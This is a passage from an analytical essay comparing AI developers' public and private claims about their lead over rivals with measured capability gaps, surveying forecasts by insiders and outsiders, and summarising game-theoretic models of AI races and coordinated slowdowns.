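The measured lag depends just as much on the rule for catching up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data, a rule that favors the follower. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The same data could also support a lag of about eight months, because the average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and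 GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

The table shows the newest measurements and some older ones for comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its results for hacking skills and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

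| Follower | Tested on | When | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Broad index | 3 December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Broad index | 3 December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
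| Open-weight models | Hacking | August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Broad set of tests | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad set of tests | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Broad index | January–May 2026 | 4 or 6 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | Broad index | Average since 2023 | 7 | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models look worse on specialized and private tests than on broad public ones. Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. These figures also leave out internal models, so Anthropic's real lead over Moonshot may be longer than three months, unless Moonshot is holding back a similar model.

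With measured gaps running from three months to eight, nobody can call a developer wrong for being off by a month or two.

### Promises to take the lead

In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that he expected Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with the letter, was only 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure.

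Llama did not take the lead in 2025. The Llama 4 models released that April trailed the best closed models, and Meta delayed Behemoth. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, dropped the Llama name and came out on 8 April 2026. It scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, slightly less than two models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released 62 days earlier. Meta seems to have been about as far behind as when Zuckerberg wrote the letter, although the comparison uses different indices and the scores are uncertain by several points. If he still expected Meta to be level or ahead by then, G was at least +2 months.

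In July 2024 Elon Musk said that xAI would have the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" that December. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it led one popular ranking for a while, but not every metric. In 2025 Musk predicted that xAI would soon be far ahead of every company except Google, and would then pass Google too.

Musk had some grounds for confidence. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 when it came out in July 2025, though GPT-5 passed both four weeks later. By March 2026 xAI was second on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Stanford HAI (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. An 8-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 51% of the time. This was impressive for a newcomer, but xAI wasn't "far ahead" of anyone. "Soon" has no deadline, but by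 November 2026 Musk was conceding that his newest model was worse than Anthropic's.

### Grading oneself against a rival

Developers also compare themselves with rivals when they publish test results for a new model. These comparisons describe the present, not the future, but a developer that misjudges where it stands today will probably misjudge who reaches the next milestone first.

DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI measured a lag of eight months. If DeepSeek believed what its results implied, its perceived lead was −2 months and its true lead was −8, so G was +6. This is the largest measured error in the collection, but DeepSeek may have presented its results selectively rather than misjudged its position. It chose which benchmarks to report, and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek left out, including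 a private software test. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It is part of a government that competes with China, but it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, claimed that its GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Opus 4.7 was then two months old, so the claim implied a lag of at most two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model significantly weaker on the private software test than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. On that test, GLM-5.2 was therefore at least two months further behind than Z.ai's claim implied. The claim covered only standard benchmarks, however, and may hold for those Z.ai chose.

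Moonshot's comparisons have held up better. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the wins in Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot could have made K3 look better by leaving out most of the 23 benchmarks where it did not beat Fable 5. Even so, the 19 wins suggest that K3 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, whereas Raschka's index puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out.

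In October, Moonshot's results showed Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This closely matches Artificial Analysis's main index, which gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

### How leaders see their pursuers

In June 2023 someone at an event in India asked Altman whether a team of three good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. He said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that they should try anyway. Many people cited his answer in early 2025, after DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost under $6 million. But that figure leaves out research, staff and failed experiments, and DeepSeek had far more than three engineers. Altman was right about the team he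 was asked about, but wrong if he also meant that no small company could get near OpenAI, which he didn't say.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's V3, released the month before, was close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the AI industry, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, with a combined score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 came out, so the lower end of Amodei's range was right.

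Amodei's estimate looks less accurate if the comparison uses DeepSeek's best model. Earlier that month DeepSeek had released R1, which was 130 days (a little over four months) behind by Raschka's measure. Against R1, Amodei's estimate of the American lead was roughly 3 to 6 months too long. He knew about R1 but considered V3 the real innovation. He also dated Anthropic's model by when the company trained it, which was months before its release. Training dates are a sensible way to compare research progress, but they make the lead look longer than release dates do, and outsiders can't check them.

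In January 2026 Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, though he added that Chinese developers had yet to show they could push beyond the frontier. Every measurement in the table is consistent with his estimate, but the estimate is vague enough that a lag half or twice as long would also have fit.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). If K3 was about 3 months behind, as Raschka's index suggests, anyone who believed those estimates had overestimated the lead by 3 to 9 months. But by CAISI's stricter standard, GLM-5.2 was 6 months behind only a few weeks earlier, so the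 low end of the estimates was right until the week K3 came out, and perhaps afterwards.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before K3, puts the best American models "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. It calls such estimates uncertain, but this one was right. The paper is better known for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is its forecast for 2028 if the US tightens export controls and stops Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. In the paper's other scenario, where the US does neither, China is only a few months behind in 2028. Both forecasts are conditional, and at most one of the conditions will be met.

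ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic for unfounded confidence in its beliefs about China. Anthropic's paper estimates the current gap cautiously, so the criticism doesn't apply there. It applies better to the paper's claim of a "high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as America's chance to break away. By December the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind, so America had not yet broken away, at least among released models. Anthropic was also asking for export controls, so it had a reason to stress both that the US was ahead and that it could lose its lead.

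Some people at trailing companies have been more pessimistic about catching up than the leaders have. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years was below 20%. Anthropic reports that executives at other top Chinese developers have worried about falling further behind because they lack chips. Judging by publicly released models, the gap did not widen in 2026. The period covered by Lin's forecast runs until at least 2029.

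Outside forecasters have been more willing to predict that Chinese developers will take the lead. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. When the page was last updated, Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena's overall ranking but had not taken and held first place. Wins on a single kind of task, such as K3's in front-end coding, don't count toward the prediction. Reaching first place is also easier than the leapfrogging Lin had in mind, since a company can top a leaderboard for a week without moving well ahead of its rivals.

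### What people wrote in private

Musk's emails from 2018 come closest to a private forecast about both the forecaster's own company and a rival. In February, when he was still on OpenAI's board, he wrote that Tesla, his car company, offered the only hope of competing with Google in AI, though he thought even that chance was small. In December, after leaving the board, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He thought it needed billions of dollars a year.

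Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google was trying to catch up, while Tesla has never trained a leading general-purpose model. Musk had overrated both Google and his own company relative to OpenAI. His December forecast is harder to call wrong because it was conditional. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and much more later, which was arguably the dramatic change he had called for. The February email was also part of Musk's effort to make OpenAI part of Tesla.

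In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. He admitted that he had been wrong to be dismissive when OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were competing over game-playing AI, and said he was now very worried. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, and Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning.

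His example shows a lag of about one year, so "multiple years" may be too pessimistic, but he knew far more about Microsoft's computing infrastructure than he put in the email. Nobody can check his estimate against later events, because Microsoft invested in OpenAI the next month and got access to leading models that way. The email does show that one well-informed executive went from underrating his rivals to fearing them after his own engineers had tried to copy their work.

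A Google engineer more clearly overrated a rival. In *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a memo that leaked in May 2023, he argued that Google's models were only slightly better than open ones and that the gap was closing astonishingly fast. SemiAnalysis, which published the leak, later scored models from that period on a combined measure. Llama 2, the leading open model of summer 2023, scored 39.9, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after the memo. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which DeepSeek matched in seven months. The engineer was right that open models would get close, but it took much longer than his memo suggested. He was only one employee, and Google may never have shared his view.

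Anthropic's pitch to investors in spring 2023 points the other way. According to TechCrunch, the company told them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind at the end of 2026, a smaller gap than the forecast suggests, but the later cycles have barely begun and the forecast could still come true. Like a public announcement, the private pitch was meant to attract money.

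### Leaders, followers and their audiences

| Who and when | Position | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | |
| Altman, June 2023 | Leader | A tiny startup can't compete | About right as worded |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Follower | Llama will lead from 2025 | Flattered Meta |
| Musk, July 2024 | Follower | Most powerful AI by December | Flattered xAI |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Leader | DeepSeek is 7–10 months behind | About right for V3 |
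| Musk, 2025 | Follower | xAI will soon be far ahead | Flattered xAI |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Leader | China is months behind | About right |
| Lin, January 2026 | Follower | Under 20% chance of a Chinese leap | Not due |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Follower | Level with models two months old | Flattered DeepSeek |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Leader | US is at least several months ahead | About right |
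| Z.ai, June 2026 | Follower | Close to the latest Claude in coding | Flattered Z.ai |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Follower | Level with two leading models | About right |
| **Private** | | | |
| Musk, 2018 | Follower | Only Tesla has any chance against Google | Overrated Google |
| Scott, June 2019 | Follower | Microsoft is years behind | Unclear |
| Google engineer, spring 2023 | Leader | Open models are closing in fast | Overrated open models |
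| Anthropic, spring 2023 | Follower | The leaders of 2025–26 will be uncatchable | Not due, doubtful |

All four public statements by leaders were about right, compared with one of the six statements by followers whose outcomes are known. This doesn't show that leaders have better judgment, because they mostly described a gap that already existed, often in terms loose enough to fit a wide range of outcomes. Zuckerberg and Musk predicted that the ranking would change, which is harder. A follower may also have more to gain from a flattering claim. Separating these explanations would require leaders' forecasts of when a particular rival will catch up, which leaders hardly ever publish.

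None of the public statements clearly overrated a rival, but both of the private ones whose outcome is known did. The audience seems to matter more than whether a statement was private. Musk and the Google engineer were both arguing for a change of course, and a frightening rival is a good argument for one. Anthropic's pitch was also private, but it made the future leaders look unbeatable, and Anthropic hoped to be one of them. Nobody has published a private and a public estimate of the same lead by the same person at the same time.

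Many of these cases were also selected in hindsight. OpenAI published Musk's emails in 2024, after he sued it, and they were useful to OpenAI because he had been so wrong about its prospects. Scott's email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The engineer's memo leaked because it was startling. An executive's email correctly guessing that a rival was five months behind would be dull, so it would probably have stayed private.

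This kind of selection could produce most of the pattern. Five public claims in the table were clearly wrong, and all five flattered the speaker. If errors in either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If flattering errors were three times as likely as unflattering ones to become famous, because people enjoy seeing a boast fail, the chance would rise to 0.75^5, or about 24%. Both figures treat the five claims as independent, but two are Musk's, so the true chances are probably higher.

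## Do people inside AI companies expect faster progress than people outside?

The heads of AI companies expect faster progress than almost anyone else, but it isn't clear that their employees do. In the most detailed survey so far, experts who work in the AI industry made much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. On the AI benchmarks with known results, nearly all of these groups have underestimated progress.

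The surveys mostly ask about AI in general, so they compare insiders' forecasts with outsiders' forecasts, not a developer's forecasts for itself with its forecasts for a rival. If a developer is equally optimistic about every company, that optimism cancels out of G.

### Who was closest?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events) and the general public were the least accurate, because they expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

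Todd also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

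Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. But Todd estimates real progress overall at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, so something the scenario places 12 months away would take 13 to 17 months.

Superforecasters, experts and the public can be compared most fairly, because they answered many of the same questions, written before anyone knew the results. AI company leaders didn't take part, so scoring them means choosing claims from interviews and essays, and the result depends on which claims are chosen. Even on a strict reading, what Zuckerberg and Altman forecast for 2025 took at most about 1.5 times as long as they said, but Grok 5 has already taken more than three times as long as Musk first said.

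"Slightly too optimistic" is an understatement for something that can take three times as long as promised. But Todd's forecast was too pessimistic, and by a larger factor. He expected AI to take 64 months to score 97% on FrontierMath, and it came within three points of that in 13 months, about a fifth of the time.

Progress also sped up during the period Todd scored, which made habitual optimists look accurate. They could do badly in a slower period. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he is frank about his own misses.

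### The expert panel

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The institute surveyed 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Prizes for accuracy gave everyone a reason to state what they really expected.

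Murphy and colleagues compared four groups of experts on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower progress. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to do so by chance. They think this challenges the popular idea that employees of AI companies are more optimistic than others.

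The challenge is weaker than it sounds because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. Comparing those 20 with the other 319 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, which would mean that the typical insider expected more progress than about three-quarters of the other experts. The comparison could easily miss a smaller but still important difference.

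Staff of the top AI labs, the group of most interest here, were the least likely to respond. They made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues compensated by giving the lab staff's answers more weight, which barely changed the results. But weighting can't correct for any difference between the staff who responded and those who didn't.

Company leaders' forecasts do differ from the panel's. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Amodei has said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. But one widely quoted contrast relied on a misreported result. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. According to *Introducing LEAP*,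 the institute had actually asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and it has since corrected the wording. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could still have answered 23% if they expected some colleagues to disagree.

The experts' early record is poor. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. However, a reader commented there that the model had solved 5 problems out of 15, so solving two or three fewer would have put it close to the 2026 forecast.

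Superforecasters are no longer clearly more cautious than experts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts did, 2047 rather than 2050. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as more questions are settled.

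The panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030. Experts with high forecasts most often cited an insider, Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would need "a year or year and a half". One skeptic instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

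Hassabis seems to have been nearly right about AI. He had in mind the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, and in September 2026, 20 months after he spoke, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved it. A survey about AI in general would record an error of about two months, but not that the solution came from a rival.

### Researchers, experts and enthusiasts

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. It conducted the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 among people who had published at top conferences and in top journals, and released the results in 2026. Todd reports that the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, which was some 27 years too late.

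Respondents' employers seem to have made little difference to their forecasts in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who hadn't. Most background factors had no significant link to when people expected AI to outperform humans at every task. The clearest exception was having studied in Asia, which went with expecting it 11 years earlier. Grace and colleagues don't list employer as an exception, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies that train frontier models.

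The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which the chance of AI taking over every task would reach 50%, and the typical answer was 17 years away. They asked others for the chance by particular years, and those answers implied a wait of 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for AI taking over every task, but 2116 for every occupation. Differences this large would hide a gap of five or ten years between insiders and outsiders unless both groups answered the same question.

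In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields the same questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

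But the experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, almost twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts may simply expect a lot of progress in their own field, and that expectation happened to be more accurate in AI.

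The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, got better forecasts from a group of enthusiasts. Around the start of 2025 it surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly on X and through its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. The forecasts were too high on a test of fixing software bugs, and their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure.

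| Who | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous mathematical problem in about 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| AI Digest forecasters | Start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest forecasters | Start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
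| Panel's experts | Mid-2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel's public | Mid-2025 | 50% on FrontierMath by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel's experts | Spring 2026 | AI does 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Panel's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI does 3.5-hour tasks with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

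### Polls of companies' own staff

OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that half of them bet it would arrive within 15 years, or by about 2035. Two years later, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 2060 as the date by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task.

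Part of the 25-year gap may come from differences between the questions. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work such as installing wiring in a house, which many definitions of AGI leave out. Hao also describes the vote as mostly a fun way to bond, and the estimates differed widely.

Staff at Conjecture, a small AI safety company, also expected AGI soon. Conjecture (2023) polled 23 employees in April 2023, and most of those who gave a date chose 2030 or 2035. The employees didn't necessarily welcome fast progress, since their most common estimate of the risk of human extinction was above 80%.

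Both polls asked about AGI from any source, so they tell us nothing about how the staff saw their own company's lead.

### Do optimists join, or do insiders become optimists?

People have more reason to work at an AI company if they expect AI to transform the world soon. The staff would then expect faster progress than outsiders do, even if working there changed nobody's mind.

Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect AGI within 5 years, 300 expect it in 5 to 20 years, and 500 expect it later or never. AI companies hire 10% of the first group, 4% of the second and 1% of the third.

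| Expected arrival of AGI | Researchers | Join an AI company | Stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| In 5 to 20 years | 300 | 12 | 288 |
| Later or never | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Share expecting it within 5 years | 20% | 54% | 19% |

In a survey, insiders would be almost three times as likely as outsiders to expect AGI within 5 years, even though nobody learned anything or changed their mind after being hired. The gap would grow if disappointed skeptics later quit.

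No source here measures the effect of self-selection at AI companies, but the AI Digest survey shows how strong it can be. Half of its forecasters expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which used a nearly identical definition, gave 2047. The surveys were more than a year apart and AI advanced in between, but much of the 17-year difference is probably because the AI Digest forecasters read a newsletter about fast AI progress and volunteered to forecast it. Surveys of researchers may have a milder version of the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

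The selection effect should be strongest among company leaders, many of whom committed their careers to AI before it worked well. This could explain why leaders' forecasts differ from the expert panel's when industry experts' forecasts don't. But the difference could also come from incentives, since leaders have investors to impress and the panel's members win prizes for accuracy.

Working at a developer could also change people's forecasts, for good or bad reasons. Todd says his early forecasts underestimated progress because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who could see the next model's results would have had less need to average the two.

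*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether AI might take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. People at frontier companies described firsthand experience of accelerating progress, along with massive commercial incentives. Academics described a skeptical culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Colleagues' attitudes may therefore explain some of the difference between insiders and outsiders by affecting what they are willing to say.

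To separate selection from the effects of the job, researchers could ask new employees for forecasts on their first day and again a year later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down similar jobs. If the new employees are more optimistic than the other group on the first day, that gap is due to selection. If the gap then widens, the increase is due to the job, and researchers can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened to see whether the job made employees more accurate. Researchers could do a small version of this study with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, because some of them will change employers.

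## What does misjudging a rival do to a race?

A developer that overrates a rival is likely to cut short safety work that it had time to finish. A developer that overrates its own lead may finish the work but lose the race to a less careful rival, so neither error is always safer. The main support for this comes from mathematical models of firms that reason correctly. An experiment, a role-playing game and some historical cases show how people behave when a rival is close. None of this evidence compares a developer's forecasts for itself with its forecasts for a rival, but it helps show what a wrong belief about the lead would do.

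### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows the team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

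A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, each team knows every team's capability. The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster with two teams.

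| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, large differences in capability (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, small differences in capability (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether they need to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take less care because they can't win otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leading team then takes care equal to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is enmity. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk.

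In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

In this formula, e is the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

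When capabilities are public knowledge, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In the example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer below that.

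Whether AI developers should know more about each other depends partly on how much a small lead matters. So far it seems to have mattered little, because developers have often lost the top position within months and stayed in business. But developers act on how much they believe a lead matters. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the leaders would soon be uncatchable, and a developer that believes this may treat a lead of a few weeks as decisive.

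### When would two firms slow down together?

In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to pace the frontier, which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability, A, grows at that speed. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk grows, or at least doesn't fall, as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, firm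 1 earns

profit = e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Its own capability raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate, β.

Two firms that pace both advance at speed g, exactly along the threshold, and run no risk. Two firms that race grow faster but may be ruined. The arithmetic is simplest if the risk above the threshold is a constant rate, λ. With a discount rate r, the value of each course to a firm, per unit of its current profit, is

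pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will keep racing unless λ is above the higher threshold of (1 − g)α, because if it slowed down, it would give up its own growth and its rival would grow anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

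| Risk of disaster, λ | What two self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a risk of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 from pacing and only 0.34 from racing, yet racing can persist. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 if it races at once, but 0.3396 if it first slows down and its rival never does. A firm that wrongly believes its rival will race regardless therefore has a good reason to race, and its racing gives the rival the same reason.

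### What if a firm sees its rival's progress late?

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, L, until it deploys them. Two firms can still agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either cheats. But a firm that cheats can race for time L before its rival notices, gaining a lead of L(1 − g) that it keeps even if its rival then races too.

With a constant risk, cheating is worth

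(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term is the profit before the rival can respond, and the second is the profit afterwards. With no lag, only the second term remains and cheating is worth the same as racing. The longer the lag, the more the cheat earns from a rival that is still holding back. Setting this value equal to the value of pacing gives the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating. The table uses the same numbers as before.

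| Risk of disaster, λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

If a period lasts a year and the lag is three months, the minimum for Anthropic's unreleased August model, pacing would survive a risk of 0.8 but not 0.7. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks or profits.

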